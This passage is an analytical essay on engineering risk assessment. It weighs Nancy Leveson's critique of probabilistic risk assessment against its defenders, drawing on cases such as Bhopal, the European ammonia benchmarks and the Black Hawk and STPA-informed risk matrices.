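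Leveson's main example is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The vent scrubber, the flare tower, the water spouts, the refrigeration unit and various instruments were all out of operation at once. She attributes this to engineering and management decisions that affected all of them, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities would have wrongly made it look like an incredible coincidence. She makes a similar argument about the *Titanic*, where confidence that the ship could not sink probably contributed to its speed, the poor watch for icebergs and the shortage of lifeboats.

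PRA does not require analysts to assume independence, however. Paté-Cornell gives the general rule:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

If the first pump has failed, the chance that the second has also failed is about 1 in 10, so the rule gives the right answer of 1 in 10,000. She considers dependence one of the main reasons to calculate risks, because people who describe them only in words tend to overlook it. Even if analysts cannot name every shared cause, they can also add a general allowance based on how often similar pumps have failed together. That works for pumps because there are records of their past failures. It would have been much harder at Bhopal, where the shared cause was the way the company ran the plant.

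### Operators, managers and guesswork

Leveson finds it ironic that risk assessments often assume a flight crew will notice a failure and respond correctly, while accident reports often blame the crew for not doing so. But Boring, Tran and colleagues (2008) report in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* that analysts have various methods for assessing human performance within a PRA. It is easier to see how these could estimate the chance that an operator skips a checklist step than the chance that a manager misjudges which experienced staff a restart needs.

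*Engineering a Safer World* says there is no effective way to include management and safety culture in PRAs, so analysts either omit them or pull a number "out of the air". The NRC's guidance partly supports this, since it lists organisational factors among the effects PRAs typically leave out.

When there are no records, someone has to judge how likely an accident is, and Leveson doubts that people do this well. She draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People who can't easily imagine how an event would happen tend to conclude that it won't. They often stop looking after finding one possible cause, and if that cause is unconvincing, they underestimate the risk. They also expect sudden, dramatic events more readily than slow changes. Shell's dismissal of the possibility of an ethylbenzene explosion fits this description. But the same lack of imagination would keep a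 scenario off an STPA list, and the scenario would then receive no attention at all. Leveson replies that a structured search makes people less likely to stop early.

Many organisations use such judgements in a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. In the grid from MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 version of the standard, a hazard that is "catastrophic" but "improbable" counts as a medium risk. Leveson objects that the categories are vague, so two people may put the same event in different boxes, and that moving the boundaries can change which risks rank highest. Users also tend to rate failures one at a time. Losing either the altitude display or the heading display may be tolerable, but a helicopter crew who lose both in fog are in serious danger.

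She also cites a 2008 paper by Anthony Cox, who showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" if the more frequent events tend to be the less severe ones. A small invented example shows how. Suppose that a matrix has only two levels on each side, with boundaries at once in 100 years and at ten deaths:

| Hazard | How often it happens | Deaths each time | Rating | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
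| Gas leak | Once in 110 years (low) | 9 (low) | Low | 0.08 |
| Fall from a ladder | Once in 50 years (high) | 1 (low) | Medium | 0.02 |
| Explosion | Once in 1,000 years (low) | 20 (high) | Medium | 0.02 |

The matrix ranks the gas leak last, although it would kill about four times as many people on average as either of the other hazards. This serious fault comes from sorting numbers into broad categories. Someone who used the numbers themselves would have ranked the hazards correctly, so Cox's result is a better argument against matrices than against probabilities.

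### The ammonia benchmarks

Leveson says she knows of no scientific test of how accurate risk matrices are, and that the few tests of PRA had "poor results each time". One source she cites is a European exercise in which several teams independently analysed the same plant.

Two such exercises involved ammonia stores. Eleven teams took part in the first, which ran from 1988 to 1990 under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) say in *ASSURANCE* that the results differed greatly but that the organisers could not examine the reasons in enough detail. The second, the ASSURANCE project of 1998 to 2001, tried to find those reasons.

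*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports how the seven ASSURANCE teams studied a real store with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to load and unload ships and trucks. Each team first looked for hazards with its own methods. The teams' lists differed in detail, but all included the most important accidents. The teams then agreed on a common set of accidents to analyse, and six of them estimated how often each would happen.

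In the first round, the estimates for some accidents differed by a factor of more than 10,000. The organisers found that many of the differences came from what the teams had assumed about the plant. For one ten-inch pipe, a team had considered a 10-metre stretch while others considered 900 metres. Some teams counted only the hours when a pipe was in use, and others counted the whole year. They also used different databases, or took different numbers from the same one, and disagreed about which causes of failure to include. The organisers therefore set common pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this change:

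| Accident | First round | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | about 30 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |

Lauridsen and colleagues write that the recalculated estimates generally agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck arm. That is true of the pipes, but their figures show two other large exceptions. Estimates for the ship arm still differed by a factor of 600, and those for the truck's tank differed more than before because one team had raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600.

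In the most revealing case, one team estimated that the truck arm would break or come loose about once in 500 years, and another estimated once in nearly 7 million years. At least one of them was wrong by a factor of more than 100. The first team had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published data covered only the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and these guesses accounted for most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the others agreed to within a factor of 100. But the pessimistic team may have been the most thorough. Driving off while still connected is an ordinary human error, and an analyst who includes only causes with published data will leave it out, as Leveson says.

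The teams also disagreed about the consequences of an accident. When they calculated how far a deadly concentration of ammonia would spread from a ruptured ship's tank in unfavourable weather, their answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. One reason was that they did not know how much of the ammonia would dissolve in the water. For the refrigerated tank, they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some imagined the whole tank vanishing, others a broken inner tank inside an intact concrete wall, and one a partly collapsed roof.

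These differences would affect planning decisions. Five teams produced maps that could be compared, each showing the area where a person who stayed outdoors all year would have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed. The area's average radius was 125 metres on one team's map and 1,310 metres on another's. The teams might not have recognised how far apart their results were. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team's own error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams.

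The results support Leveson's doubts about precise numbers, with some reservations. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues acknowledge in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that misunderstandings about the plant may have had an unusually large effect, because the teams visited it only once and had to send their questions through the organisers. The project also did not study human and managerial factors in detail, so it provides little evidence about her claims concerning organisations. But it dealt mainly with pipes, tanks and connections, which PRA should have handled fairly easily.

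Analysts can agree much more closely if they follow the same handbook. Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002), in *Benchmark risk analysis models*, compared five sets of Dutch methods and software on an imaginary plant. The participants mostly followed the national guidelines, and their results largely agreed to within a factor of ten. The differences were larger where the guidelines were less detailed. But analysts who take the same failure rate from the same handbook will agree even if that rate is wrong. Researchers can test some models of an accident's consequences, as HSE (2022), Britain's safety regulator, did by comparing predictions with ammonia concentrations measured in field trials. But nobody can run a comparable trial to check an estimate that an accident will happen once in a million years.

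### The Black Hawk and the naval vessel

Leveson also describes two cases in which her own group applied STPA to a military system and compared the results with the official risk assessment. The first was an upgrade of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the helicopter had backup hardware and the contractor had developed the software rigorously. Leveson replies that backup hardware does not protect against a design error, and that rigorous programming does not correct a bad requirement.

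Leveson's group also used STPA to find ways for things to go wrong without a failure. For example, the Black Hawk has an auxiliary power unit, which powers the rotor blades' de-icing system if a main generator stops working. The official assessment considered damage to this unit. The group also considered a crew who don't switch on a working unit when they need it. Leveson says STPA found "realistic and relatively likely" scenarios for every failure that the official assessment had dismissed as improbable.

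Her group found that the official assessment had left things out, which is reason enough to distrust its ratings. The findings don't show how inaccurate the ratings were, because Leveson gives no accident rates to compare them with. "Relatively likely" is also a judgement of likelihood, the kind she says people make badly. She points out that STPA identified the conditions behind the 1994 friendly-fire accident over Iraq, while the official assessment missed them. Her group had good reason to include that accident, but it did not predict it, since the accident was about two decades old when the group did the analysis and Leveson had already written a chapter about it.

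The second case was a new naval vessel with a computerised positioning system. According to Leveson, those responsible ignored the STPA results and put the vessel into service on the basis of the official assessment. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. She writes that the accident "sounds like" one of the STPA scenarios. The resemblance is suggestive, but a long list of scenarios has a good chance of containing one that resembles the next accident. We would need to know how many scenarios the list contained, how closely this one matched, and how often similar lists have missed the accident that happened. Both cases also come from the group that developed STPA.

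### The case for calculating anyway

Paté-Cornell argues that organisations need probabilities because they can't afford to fix everything. A hospital or space agency with a limited budget has to compare its risks, and she thinks people can't do this consistently with words such as "small" and "serious". Calculating probabilities also helps to expose weak points before an accident, and analysts have to set out their scenarios and data sources, so other people can challenge them. She accepts that records are often missing, and says analysts should then use Bayesian probability, which expresses how strongly the available evidence supports a claim and can draw on tests, near misses and expert opinion. She thinks a decision to ignore a rare but grave event should at least be explicit.

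The best test of this argument is the Reactor Safety Study, one of the first detailed PRAs, which NRC published in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT (not the Danish Jens Rasmussen), estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. NRC then announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

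But the study's ranking of the dangers was useful even though its total was unreliable. It had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error were important sources of risk, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The reviewers thought the method was valuable and wanted the NRC to use it more, and they complained that the regulators' priorities still did not reflect these findings. In March 1979, a few months after their report, a routine disturbance, a small leak and operator mistakes combined in the accident at Three Mile Island.

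The ammonia teams' estimates also agreed better on rank than on size. In the first round, all six teams that calculated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. The seventh team counted how many separate safeguards would have to fail, without estimating how reliable each one was, and ranked it among the most likely. This is evidence that leaving out probabilities can make a ranking worse. But the six teams agreed less in the recalculated figures, where only four still had the rupture as their least likely accident.

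PRA's defenders can also point to its methods for dealing with uncertainty, several of which Zio and Pedroni describe. Ranges and rival models, for example, help with doubts analysts already have. But as the pump case showed, they can't reveal a shared cause that nobody has thought of. The reviewers' complaint about the Reactor Safety Study also suggests that experts can be too confident about their ranges.

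For ordinary pumps, valves and pipes, Leveson's objections are mostly warnings about how to calculate. These parts have failure records, including some of how often they fail together, and the ammonia teams' estimates for pipes differed by a factor of less than 50 once the teams used the same inputs. Her objections are much harder to answer for organisations. Nobody can count how many times a safety culture has been tested, and one decision to cut maintenance may change dozens of failure rates at once. An analyst can still say that such a cut makes accidents more likely, but has little basis for saying by how much.

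Even a poor estimate may be good enough, depending on the decision. Engineers designing the lock on an aircraft's thrust reversers have to weigh the risk that it sticks on landing against the risk that it releases in the air. If their estimated rates for the two failures differ by a factor of 1,000, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten, they still know which failure is more common. But a planner deciding whether to allow houses 500 metres from an ammonia store gets little help from estimates that put the edge of the danger zone at either 125 metres or 1,310 metres.

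## What replaces probability in Leveson's approach, and is it enough?

Leveson considers some hazards more urgent than others, so she needs a substitute for probability. In her 2026 paper, she defines risk by how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor must stay below a certain level. Under the usual definition, an engineer would estimate how often the pressure will exceed that level and how much harm would result. Under Leveson's, the engineer would examine what keeps the pressure down. A vessel strong enough to withstand any reaction inside it is a powerful control, while a written instruction to watch the gauge is a weak one.

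An engineer can ask this before the plant is built, when there are no failure records, and can ask it about software and managers as well as valves. Taken literally, though, the definition leaves out both the severity and the likelihood of a loss. In practice Leveson keeps severity, and her 2019 paper on risk matrices changes only the likelihood side of the grid.

### Four ranks of control

For the likelihood side, Leveson suggests ranking each cause of a hazard by the best control that engineers could apply to it:

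| Rank | What engineers can do about the cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate it through the design, with strong evidence that the design works |
| 2 | Make it rarer or control it through the design |
| 3 | Detect it and limit its effects, through the design or operating procedures |
| 4 | Rely on training and procedures alone |

Leveson has turned system safety's old order of preference among safeguards into a measure.

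Her example comes from the Black Hawk helicopter. A helicopter's main rotor tends to turn the body of the aircraft the other way, and the pilots counter this with pedals that control the tail rotor. If they press the pedals too little, they may lose control and hit something. In one scenario, the crew don't realise that they have pressed too little. Leveson gives five possible reasons and suggests controls for each. She does not assign ranks, but her definitions suggest the ones in the last column:

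| Why the crew don't realise | Suggested control | Likely rank |
|---|---|---|
| The instruments malfunction in poor visibility | Backup instruments and a design that tolerates faults | 2 |
| The instruments work as intended but show too little in poor visibility | A better display, checked by a human factors expert | 2 |
| The crew misunderstand how the flight controls or engine will respond | A better display, plus training | 2, supported by 4 |
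| The crew are confused about which mode the automation is in | Better system design and feedback | 2 |
| The feedback from the controls is wrong or insufficient | Better system design and feedback | 2 |

All five causes end up in rank 2, so engineers can't use the scale to decide which to work on first. To separate them, someone would have to judge how much a better display would reduce the crew's confusion, or how often the instruments would still mislead them. Leveson accepts that the scale may be too simple, and suggests adding an estimate of how thoroughly each control deals with its cause. Engineers can calculate the benefit of a backup for failing hardware, but she says they may need "engineering judgment" for other kinds of control.

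The scale is more useful for prompting engineers to look for a better defence when they see that training is the only one they have against some cause. Confusion about modes, for example, would move to rank 1 if the designers could give the automation a single mode.

A highly ranked control can still create hazards. At Moerdijk, the system that closed the outlet to the flare was automatic and worked as designed, so it would have ranked above a control that depended on the operators' training. But it also trapped gas in the reactor. A rank applies to one cause of one hazard, so analysts have to look separately for hazards that the control itself creates.

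Leveson's group used a more elaborate version of the idea in a NASA study of human space exploration, which compared hundreds of combinations of vehicles and missions. Accident records were of little use because the designs involved new technology, such as nuclear power for spacecraft and surface rovers. Experts instead judged each hazard's "mitigation potential". They rated the cost and difficulty of the available remedy as low, medium or high, and its effectiveness on a scale from 1 to 4. A program then used weighted averages to combine these ratings with the worst possible loss to people, equipment and the mission, and ranked the designs by the result.

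With weighted averages, good scores elsewhere can make up for one badly controlled hazard, and the ranking depends on who chose the weights. But control strength makes most sense in comparisons like this one. If two spacecraft could catch fire for the same reasons, the one with better controls is safer, however often those reasons arise. The engineers would need to know more about frequency to choose between spending money on fire protection and on safer landings.

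In a second NASA project, the group assessed new software tools for air traffic controllers. Air traffic control was already very safe, so the group asked whether the tools would make it less safe. It rated each tool on, for example, whether it would reduce controllers' awareness of the traffic or change the skills they would need if they had to take over from it. Here, too, the analysts were comparing a system with a changed version of itself, so they did not need an accident rate.

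### The STPA-informed risk matrix

In *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) turned Leveson's ranks into a complete scoring system for the US Department of Defense. Both were military officers, and Leveson supervised their thesis at MIT. They interviewed 23 people who dealt with risk in defence projects, and learned that managers whose projects used experimental parts had to make up failure estimates. They also heard that some risk briefings were held mainly to "make the boss happy".

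In their method, analysts complete an STPA and then list possible safeguards for each causal scenario. A design that makes the cause rarer earns 3 points, a system that detects the cause and prompts a response earns 2, and training or procedures earn 1. Points for different types of safeguard add up, but two safeguards of the same type count only once. The total replaces probability on the matrix, although Gregorian and Yoo also match each score to a probability category from MIL-STD-882E:

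| Points | Effectiveness of the safeguards | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least | Frequent |
| 1 | Somewhat | Probable |
| 2–3 | Moderate | Occasional |
| 4–5 | Very | Remote |
| 6 | Most | Improbable |
| None, because the cause is gone | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible). Experts score how severe the outcome would be with each safeguard on its own, then average the scores and round down.

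Gregorian and Yoo tried this on an imaginary military helicopter that could fly with or without a pilot on board. In one scenario, the pilot misunderstands the flight controls and fails to act at a critical moment, which could be catastrophic. They propose three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Points | Severity with this safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|
| A system monitors the aircraft and warns the pilot of danger | 2 | 4 (negligible) |
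| An emergency system alerts the pilot and acts if the pilot does not | 2 | 3 (marginal) |
| Pilots receive better training | 1 | 2 (critical) |

The first two safeguards are of the same type, so

effectiveness = 2 + 1 = 3 (moderate)

severity = (4 + 3 + 2) ÷ 3 = 3 (marginal)

Now suppose the manager cancels the emergency system and the training. The effectiveness score falls to 2, which is still "moderate", while the severity score rises to 4, or "negligible". Removing two of the aircraft's three safeguards has therefore lowered its risk rating in the military standard's grid from medium to low. The averaging causes this fault, because a weaker safeguard lowers the average severity score even though it can't make the accident worse. Using the best severity score instead would correct it.

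The points can mislead too. In another scenario, a wiring fault stops the pilot's command from reaching the controls. Backup wiring earns 3 points, which corresponds to "occasional". A training course would raise the total to 4, or "remote", even if it helped little. A scenario without safeguards corresponds to "frequent", even if its cause is rare.

Gregorian and Yoo would prefer to use effectiveness on its own, and added the probability categories for organisations unwilling to give them up. They spaced the points equally for simplicity and acknowledge that a different scale might be more accurate. But to a manager reading the matrix, "remote" looks like an estimate of frequency, although it comes from a judgement about types of safeguard and uses no accident data.

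They also judged that safeguards could eliminate 30 of their 67 scenarios. In one, a wounded or sick pilot slumps onto the controls, and the proposed remedy combines pilot-monitoring sensors, automatic flight and remote control. But a sensor can miss something and a radio link can fail, so anyone who calls the scenario eliminated has to decide that such failures are too unlikely to matter.

Gregorian and Yoo don't test the matrix on a real aircraft or compare it with another method, but they recommend doing both. They also advise having different people score the safeguards and the severity, because those who propose a safeguard may overrate it.

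### Watching the assumptions

A control protects people only as long as the designers' assumptions about it hold. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, therefore proposes monitoring those assumptions. A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Companies often use general ones, such as leaks or a maintenance backlog. NASA collected 600 measures a month on its space shuttles before it lost Columbia in 2003, and none helped to predict the loss.

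Leveson wants indicators that are specific to the system. Each one should show when an assumption behind the design's safety has failed or is weakening. She adapted the idea from a planning method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army.

The analysts use the hazard analysis to list the assumptions that must hold for the system to be safe. At Moerdijk, the list would have included the assumption that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst. They then plan what Leveson calls "shaping actions", which help to keep an assumption true. For example, Shell could have required its supplier not to change the pellets' composition. They also plan "hedging actions" in case an assumption fails, and an automatic emergency stop would have been one. A "signpost" is an expected change that triggers a planned response, so a switch to another supplier might have triggered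 a new laboratory test. The organisation also has to check for unplanned changes, such as extra chromium compounds in a delivery.

In her 2026 paper, Leveson says that an indicator that checked for changes in the catalyst could have controlled the risk at Moerdijk. This is plausible, because Shell had thought the question worth testing in 1977, and a written assumption would have given later staff a reason to repeat the test. But the pellets still met the agreed specification after the supplier changed its process in 2011, so a check against the specification would have missed the change. To choose a better indicator, the analysts would have had to know which ingredients might matter.

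An indicator is also useless if the warning never reaches the people who have to act on it. Engineers had assumed Challenger's second O-ring would work even if the first failed. According to Leveson, tests had disproved this many years before the accident, but nobody recorded the result in the database at the NASA centre where the launch decision was made. Two years before the gas leak at Bhopal, auditors had reported broken alarms and other faulty safety devices, but the company did not make sure the plant repaired them. Leveson therefore wants an action attached to every indicator.

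No organisation can monitor every assumption, so it has to choose which ones to monitor. Leveson's criterion is "vulnerability", meaning whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. It has only two categories, possible and impossible, and the organisation should consider monitoring every assumption whose failure is possible. The organisation doesn't have to pay for expensive controls against every possible failure, but it can't dismiss a hazard at the start of a project and never look at it again.

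Leveson gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the sea wall was built to withstand likely events. She thinks that was reasonable, but in a worst-case analysis the designers would also have considered what would happen if the wall did not hold back the sea. They could then have tried to ensure that a flood would not cut off all the plant's power.

### Is this likelihood under another name?

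Leveson concedes that one could see her test of vulnerability as a judgement of likelihood, with plausibility "as a proxy". She replies that the test leaves less room for error, because deciding whether something could happen is easier than giving it a probability of 3.5 in 10 million or choosing between vague words such as "remote" and "improbable".

That is a good answer when the decision is only whether to keep watching something. Checks usually require few resources, so including an unnecessary one does little harm. But the analyst has to think about likelihood to draw the boundary between the two categories. Leveson says an assumption deserves consideration unless the likelihood of its failure is zero. She also says that engineers may treat a meteorite hitting an aircraft as impossible, although strictly it could happen. Her reason is that it has never happened and nothing has made it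 more likely, which is a judgement of likelihood based on historical records.

The plausibility test can also fail for the same reason as a probability estimate. The staff at Moerdijk would have said no if analysts had asked them whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst. They might have answered differently if asked whether the catalyst could change, because it already had. The main advantage of Leveson's method is that it leads analysts to ask whether an assumption still holds, as well as whether an accident could happen.

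Leveson says openly in her 2019 paper that her treatment of control strength assumes the controls affect likelihood. She defends this as better than applying old hardware failure rates to a new system and omitting or inventing the rest.

Control strength still covers only part of likelihood. For a single cause,

losses per year = how often the cause would arise without controls × the chance that the controls fail to prevent a loss

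and control strength concerns only the second of these. Suppose that one cause would arise 100 times a year, and that a design feature stops all but 1 in 1,000 cases. Another would arise once in 1,000 years, and the only control is training, which fails half the time. (These numbers are invented.) Then

first cause = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 losses per year

second cause = 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 losses per year

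On Leveson's scale the second cause looks worse, because its only control is training. Yet the first produces 200 times as many losses.

Control strength is therefore a rough judgement of only one part of likelihood. It is enough for comparing two ways of controlling the same cause, and often for deciding what to improve in an early design, but not for an organisation dividing a limited budget among many different hazards. It also doesn't help when a stronger control against one hazard is a weaker control against another, as with the lock on thrust reversers.

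### How much the analysts know

In *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) examined how Leveson's STAMP and another method, FRAM, deal with uncertainty. They concluded that both may reduce surprises by helping analysts understand the system and its risks better, but that organisations also need other methods to make decisions about risk.

This criticism reflects a different view of risk, which Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, has developed over many years. He describes a risk by the events the analysts have specified, their consequences, a measure of the uncertainty about both, and the knowledge on which that measure is based. The measure is usually a probability that expresses a person's degree of belief. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) distinguish this from a measurement of something physical, such as an object's length. Two analysts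 who know different things can therefore give different probabilities without either making a mistake.

Aven's view partly answers Leveson's complaint that nobody can predict how often accidents will happen, because the analyst only has to say how strongly she expects an accident, given what she knows. But other people then need to know what her number is based on. One engineer may say that a relief valve has a 1 in 10 chance of sticking because 100 out of 1,000 similar valves stuck in tests. Another may say the same about a new valve because it sounds about right. If the next ten valves all work, the first engineer has little reason to change her estimate, while the second should lower his considerably.

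Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, object that most methods treat uncertainty as doubt about the calculated probabilities. They would also rate the knowledge behind the probabilities. They call this knowledge weak if the analysts have made strong simplifications, have little reliable data, disagree with one another or poorly understand the phenomena involved. They call it strong if none of these problems applies, and moderate in between.

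Here is how Shell's belief that ethylbenzene would not react might have fared in 2014:

| What to rate | What Shell had |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | It assumed that the new pellets were equivalent to the old ones |
| Data | It had a test from 1977 on a different catalyst |
| Agreement | Staff at Moerdijk agreed, but operators at Nanhai had suspected ethylbenzene |
| Understanding | Nobody had studied how ethylbenzene behaved with the new pellets |

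Someone who worked through this list would probably have rated the knowledge as weak, even while judging an explosion extremely unlikely. That combination would have been a good reason to test the catalyst. Still, the list is easy to complete with hindsight. A rater in 2014 who didn't realise how much the pellets had changed might have regarded the 1977 test as good data.

The batteries of the Boeing 787 airliner provide another case. The batteries' manufacturer estimated, as Leveson and Thomas report, that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, when the aircraft had flown only 52,000 hours according to Gregorian and Yoo. If the estimate had been right and the failures independent, the expected number of failures would have been

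52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

and the chance of at least two would have been about 1 in 74,000. The estimate was almost certainly far too low. Boeing had chosen a new lithium-ion battery over a more stable type, so there was little experience to rely on. A rating of weak knowledge would not have produced the right number, but it would have warned managers not to rely on the one they had.

An analyst can also express weak knowledge in the measure of uncertainty itself. Aven and Zio (2011), in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, set out a framework with several ways to do this. One is to give an interval, such as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, without claiming that any value inside it is more likely than another. Another is to use evidence theory, in which she might assign 30 per cent of her belief to "the valve is faulty" and 50 per cent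 to "the valve is sound", and leave the other 20 per cent uncommitted.

These measures represent ignorance more accurately, but they may not help a manager choose. If one hazard has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, and another between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50, neither is clearly more likely. The manager has to gather more evidence or decide on other grounds, such as the cost of each remedy.

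Analysts could add a rough likelihood to every scenario in an STPA, along with a rating of how strong the knowledge behind it is. Leveson worries mainly that people will use low estimates to discard scenarios, as Shell's analysts did. An organisation could guard against this by forbidding anyone to delete a scenario because its estimated likelihood is low, especially where the knowledge is weak.

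### Putting numbers into STAMP

Some researchers have combined STAMP with methods that produce numbers, such as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows usually run from causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. Analysts can take the causes and effects from an STPA and then supply the probabilities.

Consider again the suspicion that tired maintenance crews make more mistakes. Suppose that crews are tired on 20 per cent of jobs, that a tired crew leaves a relief valve shut 3 times in 100, and that a rested crew does so once in 100. (These numbers are also invented.) Then

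chance that the valve is left shut = (0.2 × 0.03) + (0.8 × 0.01) = 0.014

If the managers ended overtime so that no crew was tired, the chance would fall to 0.01, a reduction of 29 per cent.

Maintenance records might supply some of these numbers, but experts usually have to estimate the effects of management and culture. Leveson says that an earlier model of organisations by Knut Øien, which used Bayesian networks, "leans heavily on expert judgment", as do many similar models.

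Even perfect records would not show that tiredness caused the mistakes. Tired crews may work mostly at old plants, where the valves are harder to reach. In that case the records would still show rates of 3 per cent and 1 per cent, but ending overtime might change nothing. The calculated reduction of 29 per cent is valid only if the arrow from tiredness to mistakes is right, and the calculation can't confirm that. A company could learn more by changing the shifts at some plants and comparing those plants with similar ones that kept the old shifts.

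Bayesian networks also fit STAMP awkwardly, because a standard network can't contain loops and STAMP consists largely of feedback loops. Analysts can avoid this problem by repeating the diagram for successive periods, so that this month's inspection results affect next month's maintenance, but each added link requires more probabilities.

Fuzzy ratings suit experts who would rather use words than probabilities. The analyst converts each word into a range with a peak. "Low" might run from 0 to 0.4 with a peak at 0.2, "medium" from 0.3 to 0.7 with a peak at 0.5, and "high" from 0.6 to 1 with a peak at 0.8. The analyst then averages the experts' answers and reduces the result to a single score.

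If three experts all answer "medium", the average runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and peaks at 0.5. If one answers "low", one "medium" and one "high", the average is the same. Simple averaging therefore hides whether the experts agree, which is one of the things Flage and Aven would want to know. The range reflects how vague the word is, not how much the expert knows. Such scores can help a team decide which suspected causes to investigate first, but they only summarize opinion and add no evidence that a cause is real.

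In 2025 researchers also combined STAMP with qualitative comparative analysis, which the American sociologist Charles Ragin had developed for comparing a moderate number of cases. The researchers record which control flaws were present in each accident, and look for combinations that regularly occur with a particular outcome. Suppose that eight accidents involved both missing feedback and an unchecked change to the plant, and that seven of the eight killed someone. The "consistency" of the combination is

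7 ÷ 8 = 0.875

Researchers often treat a value above about 0.8 as support for the claim that a combination is sufficient for the outcome. If there were ten fatal accidents in all, the combination accounts for seven of them, or 70 per cent, and the other three happened in some other way.

These numbers come from counting cases, so nobody has to guess a probability. The method also allows for causes that matter only in combination and for several routes to the same outcome, as Mackie's definition of a cause does. But a regular pattern doesn't prove causation, since another factor, such as the age of the plants, might explain both the flaws and the deaths. The counts also depend on the accident reports. If a report doesn't mention missing feedback, the feedback may have been adequate or the investigator may not have asked about it.

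Perrow's objection to studying only systems that failed applies here too. If every case is an accident, the researchers may learn why some accidents were fatal, but not why the accidents happened.

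## Can doubtful causes be recorded and followed up?

Ratings and networks can only cover suspicions that someone has written down. Chris Leong, Tim Kelly and Rob Alexander, computer scientists at the University of York, worked on the earlier step of recording them. The flight-trial meeting, where the managers had neglected a known gap and a junior engineer kept quiet about pilot distraction, comes from their 2017 paper.

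Leong and colleagues think hazard analysis often goes wrong when a team is short of time. The team concentrates on the doubts it already has and doesn't look for others. It also tends to drop suspected causes that it can't confirm on the day, even though more information may arrive later, such as when a draft design document is finalised or a supplier finishes a component. A question that nobody can answer in the design phase may be easy to answer a year later, but someone has to remember to ask it.

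Shell's experience with ethylbenzene fits the second complaint. If the company had kept the Nanhai operators' suspicion on a list of open questions, the arrival of a new catalyst at Moerdijk would have been an obvious time to revisit it.

Leong and colleagues offer some evidence for the first complaint. They examined ten of the standard diagrams that Britain's Ministry of Defence uses to describe military systems, and judged how well each could represent six broad kinds of cause. None covered all six. Seven showed human factors only in part and three left them out, while eight left out the environment. An analyst who works from just one of these diagrams may therefore overlook causes such as operator fatigue or a flooded runway.

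### The York checklist

The six kinds of cause are the headings of a checklist, which Leong and colleagues compiled from the literature on more than 30 safety topics. They call the entries "causal paths", meaning ways in which one thing might affect another:

| Heading | Some of the entries |
|---|---|
| Human | Staffing, fatigue, distraction |
| Organisation | Supervision, incompatible goals, supplier management |
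| Technology | Software, corrosion, display |
| Process | Oversight, maintenance, training |
| Information | Assumptions, incomplete specification |
| Environment | Weather, noise, economic conditions |

Some entries, such as "hearing limitation", are specific, but others, such as "technical" and "social", are so broad that they would hardly suggest any particular cause.

To use the checklist, the analyst draws each person, machine, organisation or task as a hexagon with one corner for each heading. An arrow from a corner of one hexagon to a corner of another stands for a possible causal path. For example, an arrow might run from the human corner of "engineer" to the process corner of "repair", with the label "expertise", because an engineer who lacks expertise might do the repair badly. (FRAM also uses hexagons, but their corners stand for the six aspects of a function.)

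The analyst then puts definite paths straight into the hazard analysis and lists those that are plausible but unconfirmed. The team keeps this list through the system's life and revisits it as information arrives. Leong and colleagues want people to postpone a judgement they can't yet make, rather than drop the question for lack of evidence.

The number of possible arrows grows quickly. Five hexagons form 10 pairs, and each pair has 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of corners, so

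possible connections = 10 × 36 = 360

before anyone considers which entry on the checklist might apply. Thirty hexagons have 15,660. Nobody would examine them all, so the analysts still have to guess where to look. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the method would work on large systems.

### Slowing an aircraft on the ground

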